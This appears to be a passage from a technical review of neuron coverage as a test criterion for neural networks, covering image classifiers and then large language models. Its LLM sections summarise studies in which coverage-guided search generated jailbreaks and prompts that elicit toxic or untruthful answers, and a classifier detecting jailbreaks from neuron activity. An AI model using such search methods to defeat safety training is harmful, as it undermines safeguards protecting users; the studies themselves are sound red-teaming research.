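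For attack success, the cautious version fits the data better. Averaged over the networks, the correlations between coverage and attack success were between −0.08 and 0.10 in seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. The exception was −0.38, for the Carlini–Wagner attack at a threshold of 0, where coverage hardly changes because most neurons are already active. The only strongly negative correlation in a single network, −0.83 in DenseNet121, also comes from this setting, in which the altered suites never raised coverage by more than 0.06%. In ResNet56, by contrast, suites with more coverage had more failures, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 for both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

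Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the study design, because each correlation is computed across test suites that differ in both attack strength and $\lambda$. A stronger attack can raise both coverage and success, which pushes the correlation up. A larger $\lambda$ can raise coverage while lowering success, which pushes it down.

Almost any competing goal would weaken an attack, so the fall from 65% to 35% is less clear evidence of harm than it looks. If the search also had to keep the picture's average brightness at some arbitrary value, it would probably cause fewer mistakes too. DeepXplore likewise found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it. To show that coverage is worse than other competing goals, Harel-Canada and colleagues would have needed to compare it with an unrelated goal of similar weight.

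Attack success is also a narrow measure of the defects a tester wants to find. A developer may learn less from 65 images that fail because of the same weakness to faint noise than from 35 failures of several kinds. Pei and colleagues accepted fewer disagreements for this reason, but they did not group failures by cause. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not either, so their results cannot show whether greater variety made up for the lost failures.

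The evidence on evenness doesn't support the general claim of bias. Coverage correlated positively with evenness in 39 of the 64 cases and negatively in 21. In several networks, the correlations with evenness were nearly the reverse of those with attack success. For FCNet10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack at a threshold of 0.2, coverage had a correlation of 0.76 with attack success and −0.70 with evenness. This makes sense because the suites started out balanced. If the attack fails on every image, an accurate network's predictions stay balanced and the evenness score is very high.

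The evidence that raising coverage does harm is strongest for naturalness. FID tended to rise with coverage, with average correlations between 0.27 and 0.53 in seven of the eight settings. For the two driving networks under PGD at a threshold of 0.2, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.78. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that increasing coverage "invariably" increases FID, but eight of the 32 correlations are negative. FID also measures distance from the original images, so any large change raises it, even one that still looks realistic.

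### Two cheap ways to raise coverage

A smaller experiment shows how the predictions can become biased. Harel-Canada and colleagues first ranked the digits by the coverage that 100 test images of each produced, at ten thresholds. The 8s came near the top, with an average rank of 2.1, and the 6s came last, with 8.6. They then altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by about 40%, to 34% of the neurons. The network classified 45% of the altered images as 8s, and 6, 1 and 9 were among its least common predictions.

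They give this suite an evenness of 0.26, which cannot be right. With 45% of the predictions in one class, the lowest possible score is 0.30, which occurs when all the other predictions fall in a single second class. But the bias towards 8 is still clear from the percentages.

Making images more like 8s raised coverage without making the network's answers more varied. The term used to raise coverage acts on each image separately, so it rewards the hundredth image for activating the "8" neurons as much as the first. DeepXplore and DeepHunter reward only activity that no earlier test has produced, so this bias towards one digit may be weaker in those tools.

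DeepXplore and DeepTest have a different problem: they turned some driving scenes completely white. If a network steers differently on a white image than on the original road, the tool can record a meaningless failure. Both tools include rules meant to keep images realistic, but evidently those rules did not stop the brightness from rising until the road disappeared. Harel-Canada and colleagues scored tests from these tools and found only one strong positive correlation between coverage and any of the three qualities. It was with the evenness of predictions on DeepTest's images at a threshold of 0.5.

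### Coverage-guided tools against plain attacks

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, with PGD, an attack that ignores coverage, to see which finds more failures. (They are a different team from Yan, Chen and colleagues, who varied the number of classes in a suite.) For each of eight networks, they generated 1,000 images with each method and counted how many the network got wrong.

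| Network | Data | Wrong on DeepHunter's images | Wrong on PGD's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | handwritten digits | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | handwritten digits | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5 | handwritten digits | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| SADL-1 | house numbers | 61.7% | 100% |
| SADL-2 | house numbers | 92.4% | 99.9% |
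| SADL-3 | house numbers | 64.4% | 100% |

PGD did better than DeepHunter on every network except VGG-16, and its largest change to any pixel was on average 3 to 100 times smaller. The comparison of pixel changes is unfair to DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Rotating a digit by a few degrees turns some white pixels black, which is the largest possible change to a pixel, but people can still read the digit.

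The table provides little evidence about coverage itself. PGD alters images specifically to cause mistakes, so it should usually find more failures than DeepHunter's random alterations, however DeepHunter chooses which altered images to keep. To measure the contribution of coverage, Yan and colleagues would have needed to run DeepHunter without coverage guidance.

Their next experiment, which is more relevant, modified the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage during the search. The attack still succeeded on almost 100% of images for all eight networks, so a tester can find many failures without adding much coverage. They don't say how tight the limit was, but the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up.

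Yan and colleagues also counted top-k patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons. The count rose almost in a straight line as they added adversarial images, and rose in nearly the same way when they added the unaltered originals instead. They concluded that counting these patterns is almost equivalent to counting the images.

### What the tests are worth for retraining

Failures are useful if they help developers improve the network. Xie and colleagues had also used them to compare networks, and found that DeepHunter's tests for one version of a network mostly ranked two other versions in the right order of quality. Yan and colleagues checked whether adding images that raise coverage to the training data makes a network more robust. They built a series of training sets for each network, adding 250 altered images in each of ten rounds and choosing those that raised coverage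 most.

Coverage rose, but none of the 11 measures of robustness improved steadily. These included the attack success rate, the network's confidence in its wrong answers and how visible the changes to the images were. Across all the networks, the correlations between coverage and these measures were between −0.4 and 0.4. Steady improvement is a demanding standard because retraining the same network twice can give somewhat different results, so the weak correlations matter more.

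Yan and colleagues then retrained the networks on either images from coverage-guided testing or PGD examples. Each method helped mainly against its own kind of image. After coverage-guided retraining, seven of the eight networks still classified only 0% to 1.1% of PGD images correctly. Retraining on PGD examples raised accuracy under PGD to between 9.6% and 50.6%. On the coverage-guided images, coverage-guided retraining raised the same seven networks' accuracy by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points, while PGD retraining changed it by −5.2 to +3.4 points.

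The eighth network, VGG-16, failed to learn from the coverage-guided images. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from about 93% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues blame the very large changes DeepHunter made to the images.

The figures for the coverage-guided images are hard to reconcile with the table above. LeNet-1 got 92.5% of DeepHunter's images wrong in the table, but only about 12% wrong in the retraining experiment, before any retraining. The two sets must contain quite different images, perhaps because one includes only images the tool selected. The failure rates in the table may therefore depend heavily on how the tool chose the images.

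#### The 2022 replication

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study and added a dataset of satellite photographs, a larger network and the one-step attack FGSM. They confirmed that gradient attacks find more failures than DeepHunter and that robustness does not rise steadily with coverage. Retraining with tests from either source also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

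They also ran the comparison that best isolates the effect of coverage. They took images that DeepHunter had altered and the network had got wrong, and divided them into those that raised coverage and those that didn't. They then retrained networks on one group or the other, updating the network after each batch as a developer would. If failures that raise coverage are more useful, the first group should produce better networks. None of the 11 robustness measures differed significantly between the groups, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, but it gave no sign of a large one.

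The two teams disagree about why retraining on one kind of test fails against the other. Yan and colleagues attributed it to how the methods alter images: DeepHunter can rotate and blur them, while PGD can only adjust pixel values. Yang and colleagues checked this by restricting DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise. Networks trained against gradient attacks did no better on these images than on rotated or blurred ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods uncover different defects even when they use the same transformations.

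But the transformations differed, because brightening a photograph moves every pixel in the same direction, while PGD computes a separate change for each pixel. A network could learn to resist PGD's changes and remain sensitive to brightness. The restricted experiment shows that rotation and blur are not the whole explanation, but the original account could still be broadly right.

A tester who uses only PGD may miss failures that ordinary changes to a picture would reveal. This is a reason to test with rotation, blur and changes in lighting, which the tester can do without selecting the resulting images by coverage.

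### Person detection

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested coverage on the harder task of finding people in photographs of crowds. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person it detects. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the people and lower when it draws false or badly placed boxes.

They altered photographs either with everyday changes such as contrast, sharpening and cropping, or with an attack that makes the detector output many false boxes. An altered photograph counted as a bug if its mAP was at most 60% of the original's, or at most 30% in a stricter version. In some runs, it also had to produce higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training data, which produced 16 detectors from runs that required higher coverage and four from runs that did not.

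The table gives the average improvement in mAP relative to the detector before retraining. That detector scored 43.5% on clean photographs and 28.7% on attacked ones.

| Bugs used for retraining | Clean photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday changes, with a coverage condition | 26.3% | 60.3% |
| Everyday changes, without one | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Attack, with a coverage condition | 26.4% | 63.5% |
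| Attack, without one | 27.2% | 67.2% |

The coverage condition brought no clear benefit. Small differences are weak evidence, because the two detectors trained on everyday changes without the condition improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on attacked photographs, and that gap is wider than any in the table. With plain neuron coverage as the condition, all four detectors improved less on attacked photographs than their counterparts without a condition. One possible reason is that the condition can only remove images from the set of bugs, which may leave fewer to train on.

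Retraining evidently helped, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bugs. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added each altered photograph together with its original, which the detector had not trained on. The extra training data alone could explain much of the improvement on clean photographs.

The condition is also weaker than requiring an increase in suite coverage. It compares an altered photograph with its own original, so a photograph can meet the condition by activating neurons that hundreds of others have already covered. The study therefore tests whether images that activate unusually many neurons make better training data, which is only part of the case for coverage-guided testing.

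Corrupting the test photographs made the original detector much worse without raising its neuron coverage. Its mAP fell from 43.5% to 25.3%, while coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was 64.8% on the clean photographs and 63.7% on the corrupted versions.

### Generators that try to stay realistic

White road scenes are useless as tests, so some later tools check whether an image is realistic before they consider its coverage. *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) presents GenFuzzer, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace the main object in a photograph. In one example, it replaces a dog in the back seat of a car with a panda. The prompt names the new object, so it also supplies the label. GenFuzzer keeps a new image only if it passes a realism filter and raises coverage.

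The share of generated images that pass depends a good deal on the filter. On animal photographs, 92% of the new images passed a filter based on FID, but only 49% passed one based on structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. On the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, only 8% passed the FID filter, while 29% passed the structural similarity filter. A filter that compares each image with its original also penalises the change that the tool was asked to make, such as turning one animal into another.

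GenFuzzer raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.7 from 5.9% to 13.2% on the animal photographs and from 54.9% to 67.2% on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that the tests are good, because the tool had discarded every image that didn't raise coverage. Missaoui and colleagues did not report how many failures the new images revealed. They compared GenFuzzer with a tool that adds random noise, which they report lowered coverage on CIFAR-10 from 54.9% to 47.0%. Adding images to a suite cannot lower its neuron coverage, so the 47.0% figure probably leaves out the original images, and the comparison may not be fair.

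In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) try to keep test images realistic by choosing changes that a camera might encounter, such as fog, rain, motion blur and poor light. They drop the usual strict limits on pixel changes because fog alters nearly every pixel. They test seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, for a total of 84 combinations.

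The way a tool chooses its seeds, the images it starts from, affects how many of them lead to failures. TensorFuzz's selection method found failures from only 7% of the available seeds, and DeepHunter's from 65%. A simple rule that shares the attempts more equally among the seeds raised this to 78%. Part of the apparent effect of a coverage criterion in older experiments may therefore come from how the tool chose its seeds.

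The choice of criterion made little difference to the outcome, and none was consistently best. Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on other altered images by 77.5 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on the original test sets by 0.4 points. Running times differed far more. A run guided by the fastest criterion, which measures how inputs spread around the centre of each class in one of the network's internal layers, took about two hours. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days.

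If seven quite different criteria lead to nearly the same improvement, the altered images they share probably account for most of it. A comparison with images kept at random would show how much guidance from the criteria adds. The improvement may also be smaller on other kinds of images, because the held-out images were altered in the same kinds of ways as the training images, and Yan and colleagues found that retraining helps most in that case.

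Other generators aim for realistic failures by learning what the data looks like. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a general shift towards such methods. Its tool creates images with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step, and does not need a curated dataset to guide it. The tool in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses neuron coverage, keeping a new input if it activates a neuron for the first time or breaks the rule under test.

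### Coverage as a target

Once people aim for a measure, it stops being a good measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Among test suites that nobody had optimised for coverage, neuron coverage rose with the number of classes, so high coverage was a reasonable sign of variety. In the experiment with digits, optimising for coverage raised it by about 40%, but nearly half of the network's answers became the same digit, so higher coverage no longer indicated more variety.

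Realism constraints prevent some of these shortcuts. A filter can reject a white road, but it may accept a 3 altered just enough that the network classifies it as an 8. Like coverage, each constraint is a measure that a generator can satisfy without producing a good test, as the disagreement between GenFuzzer's filters suggests.

Coverage can still guide a search if success is measured another way. TensorFuzz used coverage to guide its search for undefined numbers, but its success was measured by whether it found them. Yang and colleagues also judged failing images separately from coverage, by how well networks trained on them performed, and found that the images that raised coverage were no more useful than the rest.

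## Coverage criteria applied to large language models

Researchers developed these criteria mostly on image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues list applying them to other tasks and models as an open problem. A large language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron gives a new output at every token. A tester therefore has to decide which neurons to count and at which tokens. The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure when many answers are acceptable.

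### Which neurons, and at which tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers, built as a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A model's size, often given in billions, is its number of weights, and it has far fewer neurons. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 7 billion weights and 32 blocks. The attention layer in each block gives 4,096 outputs, for a total of 131,072.

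Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, count the outputs of both kinds of layer, along with the intermediate values in each. They leave out the queries, keys and values, the numbers an attention layer uses to work out which tokens matter to each other. They average each neuron's output over all the tokens of the input. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, read the neurons only at the last token of the prompt, because that token has access to everything before it. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, count a neuron if it passes the threshold at any token while the model is answering. (This is a different Xie from the first author of *DeepHunter*.) If $out(n,x,s)$ is the output of neuron $n$ at token $s$ of the answer to prompt $x$, their measure is

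$$\frac{|\{\,n \in N : out(n,x,s) > t \text{ for some } x \in T \text{ and some } s\,\}|}{|N|}.$$

A stricter version requires the neuron to pass the threshold at more than a set number of tokens in one answer. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) instead defines a neuron as active if its contribution to the token being written exceeds a threshold.

Whether a neuron counts as covered can depend on how its outputs across tokens are combined. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 over four tokens, and the threshold is 0.5. The neuron is covered if one token above the threshold is enough, but not if the criterion uses the average (0.3) or the last token (0.1). Under the any-token rule, longer answers are also more likely to cover a neuron. If a neuron is active at each token with a 1% probability, independently of the other tokens, about 87% of 200-token answers would cover it.

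Zhou and colleagues used thresholds of 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Llama-2-7B, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B, because typical outputs differ so much between models. Even within Llama-2, outputs grow from the early blocks to the late ones, so a single threshold is harder to exceed early in the network.

### What counts as a failure

Ren and colleagues trained their models further on specific tasks. Most were classification tasks, where a wrong label counted as a failure. For translation and summarisation, they measured failure by the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a text's wording matches a reference version. Xie and colleagues counted untruthful and toxic answers as failures and used other language models to identify them. Those models make mistakes, which affect the failure count.

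Other studies concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce harmful content that it would normally refuse. A jailbreak is deliberate, like an adversarial example, but it can be a long text in an unusual style rather than a slight change to an existing input. Such a text may activate neurons that earlier tests did not, whether or not the jailbreak works.

### Criteria too expensive to compute

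Zhou and colleagues dropped surprise coverage and every criterion that depends on a neuron's normal range, including k-multisection coverage (KMNC) and the boundary criteria, because they would have had to run the training data through the model. Storing the internal outputs for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, and they estimated that those prompts were only 0.0002% of the training data. They kept neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, TensorFuzz's distance measure and Neural Coverage (NLC).

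Ren and colleagues chose rather different criteria. They kept KMNC and the boundary criteria, neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), but dropped the top-k criteria, which require sorting every layer's outputs for every input. They also dropped sign-sign coverage, which compares every pair of tests, and criteria based on combinations or paths of neurons, whose number grows exponentially. Besides neuron coverage, they kept two versions of NLC and a 2023 criterion based on estimated causal links between neurons, which they applied to only three layers. They could compute the normal ranges because each task had its own, much smaller training set. But these ranges reflect activity only on that task's data, not on everything the model learned from.

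### How quickly coverage saturates

Ren and colleagues used six open models, ranging from 12 million to 7 billion weights: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 and T5. The four classification tasks were sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting equivalent questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives neuron coverage for three kinds of test suite on these tasks.

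| Model | Threshold | 5,000 varied texts | 5,000 texts, nearly all altered copies | 2,500 texts from one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 96.6% | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| BERT | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| T5 | 0.25 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Llama-2 | 0.75 | 37.1% | 28.4% | 33.9% |
| BERT | 0.75 | 83.0% | 65.7% | 59.0% |
| T5 | 0.75 | 70.1% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

At the lower threshold, a test suite with inputs from only one class, or one made almost entirely of lightly altered copies, gets nearly the same coverage score as a varied one. Raising the threshold separates the scores clearly in BERT but only slightly in T5.

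Much smaller suites can also come close to full coverage. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful requests from two categories through three models with about 7 billion weights each. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was 98% to 99%. Under the any-token rule, Xie and colleagues got 83% to 91% coverage from 1,000 prompts, all altered versions of questions from a single category. With questions from every category, coverage was 97% to 99.6%.

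Wei and colleagues reached 98% coverage in Llama-2-7B with 100 prompts at a threshold of 0.25. Zhou and colleagues ran 1,500 ordinary prompts through the same model at the same threshold and covered only 51% of the attention outputs and 77% of the feed-forward outputs. The gap must come mainly from how the two teams computed coverage, so a coverage figure for a language model means little unless it is reported with the threshold and the choice of neurons and tokens.

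None of these studies measured the coverage of just ten or twenty ordinary prompts, so the results with nine digits or two images have no direct counterpart in language models. The 100 prompts that nearly saturated coverage were harmful requests, although there is no evidence that ordinary prompts would cover less.

Some neurons may be impossible to cover with ordinary text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU in their feed-forward layers. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion weights, more than 70% of the feed-forward neurons never switched on. The layers with many such neurons were all in the first half of the network. These neurons may be permanently off, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A tester would probably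 never reach full coverage of this model at a threshold of 0.

### Ordinary prompts and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues were the first to compare ordinary prompts and jailbreaks in detail. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts and added either 500 paraphrases of those prompts, 500 plain harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks built from such requests. The table gives neuron coverage in the attention layers. The increases are relative, so an 18.9% increase from 51% is a rise of about 10 percentage points.

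| Model | Ordinary prompts | Increase from paraphrases | Increase from harmful requests | Increase from jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 37% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 53% | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 30% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Each addition had 500 prompts, so suite size does not explain the differences. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, rather than adding jailbreaks to the suite, coverage of the attention layers still rose by an average of 10.7%. Coverage of the feed-forward layers barely changed, and it fell slightly in two of the four models.

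Zhou and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is sensitive to attacks, but the jailbreaks may have raised coverage only because they are unusual texts. OPT-125M and Pythia-12B had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to defeat. Yet jailbreaks raised Pythia's coverage three times as much as plain harmful requests did. The researchers suggest that the cause in these two models may be the unusual templates and instructions that jailbreaks contain. The same could be true of Llama-2 and Gemma. A better test would compare jailbreaks that worked with similar ones that failed, but Zhou and colleagues grouped the prompts by type, not by how each model answered.

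When Zhou and colleagues measured coverage at each of the next ten tokens the model wrote, the gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases also shrank in the three larger models. If jailbreaks raised coverage because the model was producing harmful text, one might expect the gap to grow as that text appeared.

Neuron activity can still help detect an attack. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in each block, using 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks. It averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models, but with Pythia it wrongly flagged 18% of a separate set of ordinary questions. Like the methods that flag unfamiliar images, it classifies individual inputs rather than test suites.

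Wei and colleagues instead started with a suite of plain harmful requests and added different prompts to it. The requests came from two collections, SorryBench and ORBench. The table gives the average increase in coverage for five existing criteria, including neuron coverage, and for six of their own.

| Prompts added | Existing criteria, SorryBench | Existing criteria, ORBench | New criteria, SorryBench | New criteria, ORBench |
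|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Paraphrases | 7.8% | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Under the existing criteria, ordinary instructions raised coverage two to three times as much as successful jailbreaks did. Most of the increase came from the top-k criteria and TensorFuzz's measure. Neuron coverage barely rose because it was already at 99% or more.

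The two studies are consistent if coverage rises whenever a test suite gains a kind of text it lacked. Adding jailbreaks would then raise the coverage of a suite of ordinary prompts, as would adding ordinary prompts to a suite of harmful ones. This is reasonable in a general test of a model but a serious weakness in a safety test, because a tester could improve the score by adding harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes.

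#### Counting directions instead of neurons

Wei and colleagues' own criteria are meant to ignore such additions. They work as follows:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the outputs of its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these outputs vary most.
3. Score each test prompt $x$ on each direction by $f_j(x) = v_j^{T}(h(x) - \mu_0)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's output for the prompt, $\mu_0$ is the average over the 100 harmful prompts and $v_j$ is the direction.

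The simplest of the six criteria measures the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. This is neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons. Others count levels along each direction, pairs of directions, and clusters of similar prompts.

Coverage under these criteria rose by an average of 52% when a suite of 100 harmful prompts covered ten categories instead of two, while coverage under the existing criteria rose by 1%. But the new criteria depend on the 100 prompts in step 1. Coverage was 25% lower when the test prompts came only from categories missing from that set than when they came from the same categories. A suite can therefore score well without testing for a kind of harm that was left out of step 1. The advantage for jailbreaks is also uneven. In the model Vicuna on SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised coverage under the new criteria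 by 7.6%, the same amount as plain harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues also came closest to comparing successful prompts with similar unsuccessful ones. They ordered a pool of jailbreak attempts, 70% of which had failed, in batches by how much coverage each batch added. On a scale where a random order would score about 0.5, the existing criteria scored 0.56 and the new ones 0.66. The existing criteria therefore favour successful attacks only slightly, if at all.

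### Nonsense text

None of these studies added random words or meaningless strings to a test suite and measured the change in coverage. Voita and colleagues' results give some reason to expect coverage to rise. In the largest OPT model, they found 5,351 neurons that respond to particular tokens, usually variants of a single word, whatever the context. A list of words that forms no sentence could activate these neurons. But the model has about 2.4 million feed-forward neurons, so this alone would raise coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points.

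Other neurons in the OPT models respond mainly to a token's position in the text, so a long enough string of nonsense could activate some of them. This might account for part of the coverage that long jailbreak prompts add, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues compared prompts of matched length.

### Failing inputs and harmless changes

Ren and colleagues tested whether failures raise coverage more than other new inputs do. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and added either 5,000 altered versions that it misclassified, made with published attacks that misspell or replace words, or 5,000 altered versions that it still classified correctly. The table shows the increase in coverage in percentage points, first for the correctly classified versions and then for the misclassified ones. GPT-2 and Llama-2 predict each token from the tokens before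 it, the three BERT-type models read a whole text at once, and T5 combines the two designs.

| Criterion | GPT-2 and Llama-2 | BERT-type models | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |

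Almost all of the rise in boundary coverage came from altering the text, because harmless changes raised it nearly as much as the failures did. If Ren and colleagues had added only the failures, the boundary criteria would have looked very good at detecting errors. They report the average extra gain from failures as 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in their results, but the figures in their table average 0.23 percentage points.

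The clearest exception is neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 in GPT-2 and Llama-2, where failures raised coverage more than twice as much as harmless changes did. The difference was statistically significant over five repeated samples, but it was only 2.2 percentage points. Half the inputs in that suite were failures, so a tester could hardly use the measure to notice 50 failures among 5,000 prompts. Attacks may also need to change more of a text than harmless alterations do, which would exaggerate the effect of the failures.

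None of these studies repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized test suites of natural inputs, so the correlation between coverage and failures is unknown for language models answering ordinary prompts.

Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' comparison of a varied suite with larger and smaller sets of altered copies. Coverage was highest for the varied suite and lowest for the smaller set in 44 of 55 cases (Ren and colleagues give the total as 56), and most of the exceptions involved NLC or a low threshold. Kim and colleagues' objection to using this order as a standard also applies here.

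In 30 of 33 cases in a similar test, suites with two classes scored higher than equally large suites with one class, and the one-class suites scored higher than smaller ones. However, most of the two-class figures match those for the suite with all the classes to three decimal places, which is surprising because two of the four datasets have more than two classes. The test may actually have compared one class with all of them.

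### Generating prompts to raise coverage

The most favourable results come from using coverage to guide a search. Xie and colleagues repeatedly mutated prompts by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words and adding punctuation. Averaged over their criteria and four datasets, 76% of the tests for Llama-2-7B caused an untruthful or toxic answer, compared with 57% for the baseline methods. The figures for Vicuna were 49% and 43%. Coverage does seem to have helped the search. On one set of factual questions, 86% of the tests for Llama-2-7B caused such an answer when the search used the any-token version of neuron coverage to choose which prompts to keep, compared with 60% when it kept prompts at random.

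It is less certain that coverage helped to find real defects. Deleting or swapping words can change what a question means or leave it with no sensible answer, and a strange reply to a garbled question is at most a minor defect. Ren and colleagues ruled out word swaps for this reason. In a smaller trial, Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite five jailbreaks over five rounds. Choosing the rewrites that added the most coverage produced more than twice as many successful jailbreaks as choosing at random, but they tried this on only one model.

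Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 seeds under each form of guidance, using changes such as synonyms and different tenses.

| Guidance | Texts that caused a wrong label |
|---|---|
| None | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 16.04% |
| SNAC | 18.01% |
| NBC | 18.15% |
| All three | 20.45% |

Neuron coverage alone produced 15 more failures than no guidance, which could easily be chance. The gain from all three criteria together is too large to explain that way, but it may not come from coverage. The unguided method altered only the original texts, whereas the guided loop could alter a text repeatedly. With three criteria, the loop kept any text that raised at least one of them, so it had more altered texts to build on. Comparing it with a loop that kept the same number of texts at random would show how much coverage contributed. On translation and summarisation, the combined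 guidance lowered BLEU by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% without guidance, and took more than two hours.

Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage criteria can help assess simple kinds of diversity but are "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. They recommend combining several criteria and weighing their benefit against the computation they require. Their results were similar for models ranging from BERT (110 million weights) to Llama-2 (7 billion). The largest model in any of these comparisons of test suites was Gemma-2-27B. Outside testers cannot compute these criteria for models whose developers keep the weights private.

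## What a coverage figure can support in a claim of sufficient testing

A tester might cite a neuron coverage figure in support of any of three claims:

- the tests never exercised certain parts of the network;
- one test suite is better than another;
- the network has had enough testing, so testing can stop.

Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and its Discontents*, distinguish these questions for ordinary software. They write that everyone wants to know whether a test suite will detect enough bugs, but that in most settings that matter nobody can answer this directly. Coverage is a substitute for the answer, and it supports the claim about unexercised parts much better than it supports the other two claims.

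### What an inactive neuron proves

In a plain ReLU network with a coverage threshold of 0, an uncovered neuron outputs 0 on every test, so it adds nothing to any later sum. Replacing its outgoing weights with random numbers would not change any test result, so the test suite cannot reveal a fault in those weights.

The proof fails at higher thresholds. At 0.75, an uncovered neuron may have output 0.7 on thousands of tests and influenced the answer each time. If outputs are scaled within each layer, a neuron can also remain uncovered just because another neuron there always responds more strongly.

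A coverage percentage leaves out most of what a tester could use. Coverage of 90% means a tenth of the neurons stayed below the threshold, but it doesn't identify them. Usman and colleagues built a tool that lists the uncovered neurons and counts how many tests covered each of the others. They argue that covering a neuron once or a few times may not be enough, because its level of output matters too.

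Even a proven gap may not matter, because some neurons may never activate on any realistic input. Unlabelled data from the intended setting can help check this. If that data activates a neuron that no test has activated, the suite has a real gap, and the inputs responsible are good candidates for labelling. If none of the data activates the neuron, the low coverage figure is only weak evidence about the tests.

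High neuron coverage does not show that a network has been tested enough. Coverage of 100% means that each neuron has passed the activation threshold at least once, which would still be true if every answer were wrong. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, also note that a test suite with full neuron coverage can miss errors.

### Comparing suites: the evidence from ordinary software

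Coverage could still help a tester choose between two suites if the one with higher coverage usually found more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied this for ordinary code in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, then the largest study of the question. They took five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), for a total of 31,000.

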